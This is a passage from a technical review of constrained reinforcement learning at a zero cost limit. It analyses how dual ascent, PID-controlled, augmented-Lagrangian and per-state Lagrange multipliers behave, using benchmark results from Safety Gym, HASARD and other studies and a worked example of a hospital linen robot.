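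The budget in these runs was 25, so the failure does not depend on a zero limit. A zero limit could make it worse, though, because safe behaviour then has a true cost of zero, the lowest possible value. Any prediction below zero makes an action look safer than one with no violations, and a large λ magnifies that error.

When the true cost is zero, the floor biases the critic's predictions upward because it removes negative errors but leaves positive ones. With the floor, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 average about 0.004 instead of zero. At a zero budget, a learner that updated λ from these predictions would keep raising it even if the policy were completely safe. Simsir and colleagues avoid this by updating λ from the costs of completed episodes.

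Their own method needs another change to work at a zero budget, because it updates the multiplier by the relative excess, (measured cost − d)/d, which is undefined at d = 0.

### Zero and negative limits in Safety Gym

If a learner settles slightly above its limit, an obvious remedy is to lower the limit. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried this in *AutoCost* with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal or push a box to it. Depending on the task, the robot incurs a cost for entering marked hazard zones or touching pillars.

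With a limit of 0.5 per episode, both algorithms brought the average cost down to 0.5. With a limit of zero, both still had violations after training had converged. He and colleagues then used negative limits, which no policy can meet:

| Cost limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Average cost of about 0.5 | Average cost of about 0.5 |
| 0 | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| −0.1 | Almost no violations | Much the same as at zero |
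| −1.0 | No violations, large loss of reward | Much the same as at zero |

They attribute CPO's response to its update rule. When CPO calculates that its limit is out of reach, it ignores the reward and only reduces cost. A limit of −1.0 therefore makes CPO mostly minimise cost, which accounts for both the safety and the lost reward. The milder effect at −0.1 may come from CPO's linear forecast of how a policy change affects cost. The forecast can fall slightly below zero even though the cost cannot, and CPO would then still give some weight to the reward.

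For PPO-Lagrangian, He and colleagues say only that a negative limit applies roughly the same penalty at each policy update. The formula suggests why the effect might be small. If the average cost is 2, lowering the limit from 0 to −1 makes λ rise by 3η instead of 2η per update, but this larger increase gives the policy no new information about which actions are dangerous.

The observed result could have two explanations. The multiplier λ may have been too low throughout, in which case a longer run or a larger step size would help. Or λ may already have been so high that cost dominated the objective. Raising it further would then have little effect, since going from 200 to 400 only changes the weight of the cost from 99.5 to 99.75 per cent, and the remaining violations would come from poor cost estimates or random actions. He and colleagues do not report the values of λ, which would help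 to distinguish these explanations.

He and colleagues' main comparison, with five random seeds per algorithm, confirms the result at a limit of zero. In four tasks with a simple mobile robot, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations. Both did once they added a second cost found by an evolutionary search. The policies were therefore capable of safe behaviour, and the algorithms failed because of how they learned from the original cost.

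### Pushing a box with a limit of zero

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, lowered the cost limit from the usual 25 to zero in Safety Gym's box-pushing tasks. An episode's cost is the number of time steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle. They trained each algorithm with four seeds and tested each final policy for 50 episodes without exploration noise. One of the algorithms was TRPO-Lagrangian, which is closely related to PPO-Lagrangian but updates the policy differently.

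The paper's own method makes the learning task easier because the learned policy only chooses intermediate destinations. A planner that knows roughly where the obstacles are computes a safe path to each one. The table gives the share of successful episodes, followed by the average cost.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | Policy with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 11%, 28.00 | 1%, 1.41 | 5%, 0.00 | 55%, 0.00 |
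| PointPush1 | 77%, 5.04 | 0%, 8.34 | 8%, 1.39 | 84%, 0.00 |
| CarPush1 | 83%, 14.44 | 2%, 2.28 | 11%, 3.64 | 88%, 0.00 |
| AntPush1 | 2%, 9.35 | 0%, 0.00 | 0%, 0.00 | 79%, 0.48 |
| PointPush2 | 40%, 27.40 | 3%, 4.81 | 2%, 4.73 | 57%, 0.00 |
| CarPush2 | 38%, 41.58 | 1%, 54.02 | 0%, 7.28 | 58%, 0.25 |

The planner's results show that robots can do these tasks with few or no violations. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in at most 3 per cent of episodes in each of the six tasks and had violations in five of them. Overcaution alone does not seem to explain these failures. In a separate test with episodes of fixed length, PPO-Lagrangian's average reward in PointPush1 was −5.61 and its average cost was 6.61. The reward measures the robot's progress towards the box and the box's progress towards the goal, so a robot that stood still would have earned about zero.

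Yang and colleagues attribute the poor rewards to training instability caused by the stricter limit, but they did not run the same algorithms at a limit of 25 for comparison. Ji and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, though they used different code and a revised version of the tasks. At that limit, their PPO-Lagrangian earned 98 per cent of the reward of unconstrained PPO in PointPush1, with a cost a third above the limit. Unconstrained PPO is a weak baseline there, since another constrained algorithm earned more than five times as much. The comparison supports the view that the limit matters, but does not show how much.

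In a further experiment with a simpler task, Yang and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian to train a robot only to reach nearby points without touching obstacles. The cost during training still never reached zero, so the difficulty does not come only from long tasks or from pushing boxes.

A multiplier that only rises can still work well. The planner in the same paper raises λ while a proposed path violates the obstacle constraint and stops as soon as the path is acceptable. Yang and colleagues say this works because the cost is never negative. The planner can also calculate each proposed path's collisions directly, whereas the reinforcement learner has to estimate them from sampled runs using a critic.

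In a physical version of the task, with ten different layouts, TRPO-Lagrangian had no violations and no successes. The robot arm moved towards the box but never pushed it to the goal. The method with the planner succeeded eight times out of ten, also without violations.

### Varying the budget in HASARD

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only camera images and has to, for example, collect items without stepping on lava or climb down into a cave without falling. The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid all costs.

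In one experiment, PPO-Lagrangian was trained on the easiest level with one budget above the default and one below. Its cost stayed close to each budget, and tighter budgets led to lower rewards. In some tasks, reward fell out of proportion to the change in budget. Both budgets were positive, so the multiplier could still fall.

In a separate experiment, Tomilin and colleagues set the budget to zero and made violations more serious. Depending on the task, a violation ended the episode or wiped out much of the agent's progress. For comparison, they also trained plain PPO, which ignores costs, and a version of PPO that subtracts each cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. The table gives rewards followed by costs, averaged over the last ten data points of five seeds.

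| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, default budget | PPO-Lagrangian, zero budget | Fixed penalty, serious violations | Plain PPO, serious violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.51, 52.41 | 0.01, 0.00 | 5.19, 0.03 | 13.97, 0.70 |
| Volcanic Venture | 42.40, 52.00 | 1.15, 12.49 | 0.65, 15.83 | 15.47, 1410 |
| Remedy Rush | 36.37, 5.25 | 0.01, 0.19 | 0.01, 0.21 | 18.09, 8.28 |
| Collateral Damage | 29.09, 5.61 | 0.15, 0.54 | 0.47, 0.55 | 10.12, 9.40 |
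| Precipice Plunge | 147.24, 44.96 | 194.4, 0.65 | 37.00, 10.00 | 38.40, 10.00 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 21.49, 5.62 | 0.03, 0.13 | 0.67, 0.87 | 3.73, 12.52 |

At a zero budget, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues report that the agent consistently chose to do nothing. The multiplier does not explain all of this, because the agent trained with a fixed penalty also earned less than 1 in four of the tasks. Severe consequences for early mistakes can evidently make an agent passive even when λ does not rise.

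The Armament Burden task gives better evidence against the multiplier. The agent must carry weapons back to its starting point without exceeding a weight limit. In the strict version, it drops everything when it exceeds the limit, and each breach adds 10 to the cost. Plain PPO learned to leave the heavy weapons alone because they brought no reward, and its average cost of 0.70 amounts to about 7 breaches per 100 episodes. The fixed penalty reduced the average cost to 0.03 and kept a reward of 5.19. PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to zero but lost almost all of the reward. One would expect this result if λ rose early in training and stayed high, but Tomilin and colleagues do not report its values for this task.

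The exception is Precipice Plunge, where PPO-Lagrangian earned more at a zero budget than at the default one. A fall ends the episode, so an agent that avoids falls also gets further down the cave. Tomilin and colleagues describe the learned policy as reaching the bottom without a single fall, but its average cost of 0.65 suggests that it fell in some episodes. If each fall adds 10 to the cost, as the figures for plain PPO imply, the agent fell in about 1 episode in 15.

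### Frequent contact costs and rare violations

These benchmarks differ from the linen robot mainly in how often costs occur. Ji and colleagues report an average cost of about 48 per episode for unconstrained PPO in one of the standard navigation tasks. The robot's shortcut has a cost of 0.01 per run, almost 5,000 times less. With a step size of 0.035 and a limit of zero, a cost of 48 raises λ by about 1.7 per update, so λ would pass 200 after about 120 updates if the policy did not improve. On the shortcut, 120 updates would raise λ by 0.04.

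The experiments therefore mostly show the problems of a multiplier that rises too fast, such as overshooting, passivity and unstable training. They provide little evidence about a multiplier that hardly moves because violations are rare. These two problems require opposite changes to the step size, so a designer who lowers it after seeing passive agents in a benchmark could leave a robot whose logical violations are rare practically unconstrained.

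The costs also differ in structure. Many of the benchmark robots can sense a hazard before they reach it, and each step inside the zone adds to the cost, so the critic gets many examples of danger. At the ward door, by contrast, 99 out of 100 dangerous runs look exactly like safe ones.

Benchmark evaluations are also too short to detect rare violations. Yang and colleagues tested each policy for 50 episodes. A policy that breaks its rule in 1 episode in 100 would complete 50 episodes without a violation 61 per cent of the time, and 200 episodes, the total for four seeds, 13 per cent of the time. A robot that always takes the shortcut could therefore record an average cost of 0.00 in such a test.

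## Multipliers set by a PID controller

Dual ascent reacts slowly with a small step size and overshoots with a large one. Engineers have long corrected such faults with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the usual device for holding a temperature or a motor's speed at a set value. It responds to the current error and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use a PID controller to set the multiplier in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

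### Dual ascent as integral control

An integral controller sets its output in proportion to the accumulated error. Dual ascent does the same, because apart from the floor at zero, λ is η times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. It peaks only when the cost is back at the limit, and the high λ then makes the policy too cautious. If the cost swings around its limit like a sine wave, λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind it. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot.

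Their controller performs four calculations after each batch:

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here J_C is the measured cost, I starts at zero, and the gains K_P, K_I and K_D weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is ordinary dual ascent with step size K_I. The projection on I prevents a long safe stretch from offsetting later violations. The projection on ∂ makes the derivative term respond only to rising costs, and the last projection keeps λ nonnegative.

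Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 35 to 15. The proportional term switches immediately from raising the multiplier λ to lowering it, while the integral term I has only begun to shrink. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20, the derivative term raises λ before the cost reaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues explain the damping with an older analysis by Platt and Barr. For minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, gradient descent on x combined with dual ascent behaves like a weight on a spring:

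ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The dots are derivatives with respect to training time, α is the step size for λ, and the matrix A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, the system settles at a solution, possibly after many oscillations. A proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only add friction.

### Robots with positive cost limits

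The 2020 experiments combined the controller with PPO in Safety Gym. The robots were a simple point, a car and a four-legged walker with 12 joints, and the cost limits in the main text ranged from 25 to 200 per episode. In a task where the walker had to press buttons, dual ascent with K_I = 0.01 made the cost oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits.

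In a second task for the walker, with a limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Under dual ascent, larger values made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the return also fell. The button task showed why the return fell. At K_I = 0.1, noise in the cost estimates made the multiplier swing between extremes. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady, and the robot could learn from the reward in every iteration.

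To measure the trade-off, they summed the excess cost over all of training and compared it with the final return. Proportional-integral control achieved high returns with a lower total excess than dual ascent reached at any K_I they tried. Its total excess was lower in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task.

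The paper has no run with a limit of zero. Its lowest limit is 10, in an appendix experiment where the point robot's limit rises to 35 after 5 million steps.

### The rule at a limit of zero

With d = 0, Δ is the measured cost, which is never negative. The integral I therefore never falls, and λ is always at least K_I I. The proportional term can no longer pull λ below this value when the policy is safe. The derivative term can no longer raise λ before a violation occurs, because any rise in cost from zero is already a violation.

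Suppose the linen robot makes five batches of 20 runs, with one violation in each of the first and fourth batches. The gains are K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.

| Batch | Measured cost | I | Proportional term | Integral term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
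| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The multiplier rises slowly, apart from two brief spikes. With K_D = 1, the spikes would be about twice as high and the other three values would stay the same.

All these values are far below 200, the threshold for giving up the shortcut. With K_P = 4,000, a single violation would raise λ to 200, but only for one update. Stooke and colleagues divide the Lagrangian by 1 + λ in all their experiments. With this scaling, the batch with the violation makes the shortcut look worse by about 0.04. Every clean batch has λ close to zero and makes the shortcut look better by almost 2, so the robot would keep taking it.

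Smoothing spreads out the spikes. Stooke and colleagues feed the proportional term a moving average in which the latest batch has a weight of 5 per cent, so on average the term equals K_P times the recent violation probability. The term fades once the robot stops taking the shortcut. At K_P = 40,000, it could hold λ at 200 by itself only if the violation probability stayed at 0.005, which means the robot would have to take the shortcut in every second run. Stooke and colleagues therefore keep the integral term, which they consider necessary to eliminate violations in the long run.

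Only the floor can hold λ at 200 without further violations. The floor is K_I times the sum of all measured costs, so with K_I = 0.1 the sum has to reach 2,000, which takes 40,000 violations in batches of 20. The other two gains change how quickly these violations accumulate but not how many are required. A neural network may settle on the safe route sooner because it does not optimise its policy from scratch after every update, but the controller does not guarantee this.

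PID control is more useful against frequent violations early in training. In the earlier case of a robot that enters the ward unwashed in half of its runs, dual ascent left λ stuck at 2,500 after 100 updates. With a PID controller using K_P = 500 and K_I = 0.5, λ starts at about 250, reaches 275 after 100 updates and drops to 25 as soon as the violations stop. This removes the lag and most of the permanent overshoot. But a floor of 25 is much too low to rule out the shortcut, whose violations are rare.

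In the same paper, Stooke and colleagues also address the size of the threshold. They multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. With this scaling, the learning curves hardly changed when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller. For the robot's two routes, the exact reward gradient is 200 times as long as the cost gradient, so the scaling would lower the threshold from 200 to 1. At K_I = 0.05, λ would reach the threshold after about 2,000 updates instead of 400,000. But the learner has to estimate the cost gradient from its data. In a batch without violations, an estimate based only on that batch's costs is zero, and the ratio is undefined. A cost critic can supply a nonzero estimate only if it has already learned that the shortcut is dangerous.

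The damping argument also weakens when the budget is zero. In the adjustable-speed problem g = v², so the extra friction is 4βv², which shrinks from 0.04β at v = 0.1 to 0.0004β at v = 0.01. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at an interior minimum, so the same happens with any smooth cost whose minimum is zero, unless the safe policy lies at the edge of the permitted range and the cost rises steeply from there.

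Convergence proofs for such controllers usually exclude this case. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) assumes a constraint qualification, a regularity condition under which optimal multipliers exist. The main one it uses requires the gradients of all active constraints to be linearly independent, which is impossible if any of them is zero. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that proportional-integral control amounts to gradient steps on a Lagrangian with an added quadratic penalty. The paper's convergence guarantees also cover only strict solutions that meet a regularity condition.

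Mechanisms that lower a multiplier also depend on slack. Centorrino and colleagues include an "anti-windup" rule that returns the integral term to zero while the constraint has slack. This rule never takes effect when the limit is zero and costs are nonnegative. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) discuss "dual restarts", an earlier method that resets a multiplier once its constraint is strictly satisfied. They warn that noisy estimates can trigger a reset by mistake. With a zero limit, a strict test would never trigger a reset, but a looser test, passed by any batch without a violation, would reset λ after most of the robot's batches on the shortcut.

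### The Leiden comparison

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025, revised March 2026) compares PID control with simpler ways of setting the multiplier. It reports 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four tasks a point robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot has to keep to a speed limit.

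The first 2,000 runs kept λ fixed. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each value, and plotted the returns against the costs. The other 480 runs compared three methods at two cost limits per task: the best fixed multiplier for that limit, gradient updates and PID control. Each run lasted 35 million steps. The table gives average return followed by average cost at the lower limit, both over the last 5 per cent of training.

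| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Gradient updates | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 | 3.8, 15.6 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.6, 8.9 | 2.0, 10.7 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292, 6.3 | 1,683, 24.5 | 1,444, 26.6 |
| Walker | 25 | 2,669, 3.0 | 3,128, 22.6 | 3,132, 29.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 2,862, 4.8 | 2,746, 22.3 | 2,965, 16.8 |
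| Ant | 25 | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |

No method was consistently best. Among methods that stayed within the limit, gradient updates had the highest average return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, every method exceeded the limit. The best method often changed with the limit. In the Button and Push tasks, it was gradient updates at a limit of 10 and PID at 25.

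At the tighter limits, PID's average cost was too high in five of eight tasks, compared with one for gradient updates. At the looser limits (25 for navigation and 400 for speed), it was too high in two tasks with PID and three with gradient updates. The choice of gains may partly explain these results. Spoor and colleagues tested a single PID setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, while the gradient method's step size was 0.035, 350 times the integral gain. If λ is updated once per round of data collection, a whole training run on the linen robot's shortcut would raise it by about 0.6 under the gradient rule and by about 0.002 through the PID controller's integral term.

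The study's more general contribution is to measure how restrictive a limit is by the slope of the curve of best return against cost. Where the curve is steep, a slightly tighter limit means a much lower best return. In the Circle task the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. In the Button task the slope hardly changes. The Hopper curve is steep up to about 25, flatter until about 300 and then steep again. The same limit can therefore be harsh in one task and mild in another. Spoor and colleagues add that a steep slope does not mean a task is harder to learn.

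This slope is also the optimal multiplier, as in the linen robot's problems. The Circle and Hopper curves are steep at low cost, which suggests that a limit of zero would need a larger multiplier on those tasks than the usual limit of 25 does. But the study does not test a limit of zero, and the lowest limit it recommends for future benchmarks is 5.

The results also varied widely between seeds. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that more runs end up within the real limit. If the real limit is zero, a stricter one would have to be negative. He and colleagues tried a negative limit with PPO-Lagrangian, and it had little effect.

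### Controllers proposed in 2026

Recent work confirms that PID multipliers need careful tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tried several sets of gains on a task with more than one constraint, and only a narrow range, around K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a PID multiplier restricts how often a dialogue agent hands out vouchers. One early rise in the penalty was enough when the limit was 30 per cent, but at 20 per cent the agent drifted back towards the limit and the controller produced a second spike in the penalty.

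Active disturbance rejection control goes further than PID. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, add two components. One estimates how noise and policy changes are disturbing the cost, so that the multiplier can compensate for them. The other replaces the fixed limit with a target r(t) that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly towards d. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target is

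r(t) = d + (J_C(0) − d)(1 + c_r t)e^(−c_r t),

where c_r sets the speed.

Zhang and colleagues tested three robots in four tasks each, with four learning algorithms, five seeds and a cost limit of 25. When PPO steered a racing car towards a goal, 81 per cent of training episodes exceeded the limit with dual ascent, 72 per cent with PID and 47 per cent with the new controller. But with TD3, in one task where a car presses buttons, about 99 per cent of episodes exceeded the limit under all three methods. In a hopping task with TRPO, the new controller reduced the share from 39 per cent under PID to 1 per cent, but the return fell by a quarter.

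They report no run at a zero limit. With that limit, the moving target would act as a temporary positive budget, and the integral could fall whenever the cost was below the target. This could prevent some of the early overshoot. But for a robot that starts with a violation probability of 0.5, with c_r = 0.1 and t counting updates, the target drops to 0.02 after 50 updates and 0.00025 after 100. From then on, the integral can hardly fall.

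The paper's theory does not fill this gap. In its simplified model, the cost can converge to any limit, even a negative one, which is impossible for a nonnegative cost. The paper also shows that the cost in this model eventually stays within the limit, but only if the target settles a fixed distance below the limit, and at d = 0 that target would be negative.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) keeps the PID rule but adds an intrinsic cost to the environment's cost in the rule's input. At a zero limit, the intrinsic cost could give the controller a nonzero error even in batches without a violation. However, it would have to be zero for safe behaviour, or the integral would keep growing after the robot had learned the safe route.

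## Augmented Lagrangians and multipliers for each state

The proportional term of a PID controller acts much like a quadratic penalty on constraint violation. An augmented Lagrangian includes such a penalty explicitly. For a budget d it is

L_ρ(π, λ) = J_R(π) − [max(0, λ + ρ(J_C(π) − d))² − λ²] / (2ρ),

where ρ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The method looks for a policy that maximises this expression and then updates the multiplier:

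λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(J_C(π) − d)).

If d = 0 and costs are never negative, λ + ρJ_C is never negative either, so neither maximum has any effect. The two formulas become

L_ρ(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) − (ρ/2)J_C(π)²,  λ ← λ + ρJ_C(π).

The multiplier update is ordinary dual ascent with step size ρ, and only the policy's objective is new. Each extra unit of cost now lowers the objective by λ + ρJ_C instead of λ, so the policy already responds to the multiplier's updated value.

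### The robot with exact costs

Let x be the share of runs in which the robot takes the shortcut. Its return is 8 + 2x and its violation probability is 0.01x. With ρ = 1,000, the augmented Lagrangian is

8 + (2 − 0.01λ)x − 0.05x².

At λ = 0 the best choice is x = 1, and λ rises by 1,000 · 0.01 = 10. The same happens in each of the first 20 updates, which bring λ to 200. The objective is then 8 − 0.05x², so the robot always takes the safe route.

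Plain dual ascent with a step size of 1,000 does about as well, also reaching λ = 200 in 20 updates. The two routes tie at that value, so it may need one more update, which takes λ to 210. Overshooting the threshold does no harm in an exact finite problem with a zero budget, because every larger multiplier is also optimal.

The methods differ more when the step is large. With ρ = 100,000, the augmented objective at λ = 0 is 8 + 2x − 5x². The robot takes the shortcut in a fifth of its runs, and λ rises to exactly 200. Plain dual ascent with the same step size raises λ to 1,000. *Two Innovations in Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Convex Optimization* (Eckstein and Yu, 2025) reviews the general explanation, which is that the augmented Lagrangian method is the proximal point algorithm applied to the dual problem. Each new multiplier λ′ minimises the dual function plus a penalty of (λ′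 − λ)²/(2ρ) for moving away from the old one. The robot's dual function is flat above 200, so a larger multiplier would increase the penalty without reducing the dual function.

This matters most when the budget is positive. With d = 0.001, the robot should take the shortcut in one run out of ten. Plain dual ascent with a step size of 1,000 raises λ by 9 whenever the robot takes the shortcut and lowers it by 1 whenever it does not, so the policy keeps switching between "always" and "never" and is right only on average. The augmented Lagrangian reaches λ = 200 after 23 updates. Many policies tie under the plain Lagrangian at that multiplier, but the quadratic term makes the correct mixture, x = 0.1, the only maximum.

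Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove this kind of convergence for the final policy rather than an average over all policies. Their proof rewrites a finite problem as a linear program over occupancy measures, which makes the augmented objective concave. About 1/ε² multiplier updates then bring both the return and the violation within ε of their targets, if the error in each policy optimisation shrinks as 1/t², where t counts the updates. This takes about 1/ε⁶ policy gradient evaluations in total. Slater's condition is not among the theorem's stated assumptions, and a feasible finite problem has an optimal multiplier without it. In a small grid with a cliff, the method settled smoothly while a standard primal-dual algorithm oscillated. On larger control tasks with neural networks, it performed about as well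 as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

### Where the quadratic term stops helping

The quadratic term cannot replace a sufficiently large λ, because the square of a small cost is much smaller than the cost itself and has zero slope at zero cost. If λ stays at 0 in the two-route problem, the best policy has a violation probability of 200/ρ once ρ exceeds 20,000. At ρ = 1,000,000, the robot still takes the shortcut in 2 per cent of runs. Increasing ρ further reduces the risk but never removes it, and Lu and colleagues warn that a very large penalty makes the optimisation ill-conditioned.

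If no finite multiplier exists, the augmented Lagrangian does not create one. When the robot chooses its speed v, the objective is

8 + 2v − λv² − (ρ/2)v⁴.

At the best speed, λ + ρv² equals 1/v, so the new multiplier is 1/v and satisfies λ_new = λ + ρ/λ_new². It grows roughly as (3ρk)^(1/3), the same rate as in plain dual ascent. If ρ doubles after every update, λ grows faster, by about 26 per cent per update, and the violation probability falls by about 37 per cent, but both λ and ρ go to infinity.

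*Convergence analysis of primal-dual augmented Lagrangian methods and duality theory* (2024) shows that any limit point of the multipliers and penalty weights must solve the augmented dual problem to within a tolerance. When the tolerance is zero, λ and ρ can converge only to an exact solution. They diverge in the speed problem because its augmented dual has no exact solution.

λ also diverges when the problem is infeasible, but the policy can still converge to something useful. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, the method approaches solutions of the "closest feasible problem". For the robot with fixed exploration noise, that problem has a budget of 0.0005, the lowest risk the robot can achieve.

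### Squaring a sampled cost

A learner has only an estimate of J_C, and the square of an unbiased estimate is biased upwards by the estimate's variance. In a batch of n runs with violation probability p, the expected square of the measured rate is

p² + p(1 − p)/n.

For 20 runs on the shortcut, this is 0.000595, almost six times the true value of 0.0001. Most of the excess is proportional to p, so it acts like adding ρ/(2n) to the multiplier, which is 25 when ρ = 1,000 and n = 20.

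At a zero budget, the bias is zero for a policy that never violates the rule and increases the penalty for every other policy, so it favours caution. But the bias depends on the batch size, so changing the batch size also changes the effective penalty.

*Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses two independent samples and multiplies a constraint value from one by a derivative from the other. This removes the bias, but the product varies widely when violations are rare. If the robot estimated J_C² by multiplying the violation rates of two batches of 20 shortcut runs, the result would be zero about 97 per cent of the time, because the product is nonzero only when both batches contain a violation.

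### Constraints at every time step

In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) require the expected value of a safety signal g to be at most zero at every time step. They suggest replacing g with its positive part, g⁺ = max(0, g), so that safe steps can't offset unsafe ones when the values are summed over time. The sum is then zero only if the expected value of g⁺ is zero at every step, and one multiplier can be used for all time steps.

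Their sufficient condition for strong duality has two parts. The set of feasible policies must have a nonempty relative interior, and every policy that satisfies the constraint on the total must also satisfy it at each step. The proof applies the duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues, which requires Slater's condition, but Slater's condition fails once the cost is g⁺. Even a set with a single policy has a nonempty relative interior, so the first part does not restore the margin that Slater's condition requires. The adjustable-speed problem with the lift meets both parts and still has a duality gap of 1. In a finite problem, linear programming duality repairs the proof.

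The surrogate objective of Li and colleagues changes the reward at each step to

r − λg⁺ − (ρ/2)(g⁺)².

Any standard algorithm can maximise this, and the squaring causes no sampling bias because it applies to the cost of a single step. But if the cost is 0 or 1, its square equals the cost, and the reward is r − (λ + ρ/2)g⁺. The quadratic term has then become an ordinary linear penalty, which no longer fades as the violation probability approaches zero. For the linen robot, any ρ above 400 would rule out the shortcut even with λ = 0.

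One experiment used a grid of 30 cells, where unsafe cells had a cost of 1 and the others 0. Policies converged faster and violated the constraint less with ρ = 1 or 2 than without the quadratic term. With these costs, however, those settings are equivalent to starting plain dual ascent at λ = 0.5 or 1 instead of 0. Another task, in which a pendulum had to avoid a range of angles, also used a cost of 0 or 1.

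The cost varied with the size of the violation only for a simulated running robot with a speed limit of 1. Li and colleagues multiplied ρ by 1.5 every 160,000 steps. Larger starting values of ρ gave faster convergence and fewer violations, but with a starting value of 2.0 the penalty hindered exploration.

### A multiplier network

A limit on average cost lets a policy be dangerous from some starting states if it is safe enough from others. *Feasible Actor-Critic* therefore limits the expected cost from each starting state separately. Since a continuous problem has infinitely many states, a neural network computes the multiplier λ(s) from the state s. Training raises λ(s) where the predicted cost exceeds the limit and lowers it where the cost is below the limit.

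The network's multipliers also indicate how dangerous each state is. A multiplier of zero indicates that the constraint does not restrict the policy from that state, and a finite positive multiplier indicates that the state lies at the edge of the feasible region. If no policy can meet the limit from a state, its multiplier tends to infinity.

In two Safety Gym tasks, the limit allowed dangerous actions in 10 per cent of steps. When a point robot had to press buttons, the multiplier network's policies exceeded this limit in 3 of 100 test episodes, compared with 52 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 66 for PPO-Lagrangian and 73 for CPO. When a car had to reach a goal, they exceeded it in 8 episodes, compared with between 47 and 77 for the other methods. The network's policies also earned the lowest return in both tasks.

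Much of this advantage depends on the limit being positive. At a zero budget, both kinds of constraint allow the same policies, because costs are never negative. A multiplier network can still help if some starting states are infeasible. Suppose the linen robot begins 1 run in 100 at a charging point where a passer-by may push it into the ward. Those runs would make a single multiplier rise forever. Separate multipliers would confine the rise to the charging point, though a network may spread it to nearby states.

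The multipliers are harder to interpret as a map of danger when the cost limit is zero. No state has a cost below the limit, so the update rule never lowers a λ(s) that is too large. In the adjustable-speed problem, λ(s) tends to infinity even though the slowest crawl is safe, so a growing multiplier doesn't prove that a state is infeasible. In its Safety Gym tasks, the paper treats values above 2 as infinite, a heuristic cutoff based on the scale of rewards and costs there. The linen robot's threshold is finite but far above this cutoff, at 200.

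The theory does not cover this case either. It assumes strong duality for simplicity, and its comparison of returns also assumes convexity and Slater's condition. The paper lists oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier updates as remaining problems.

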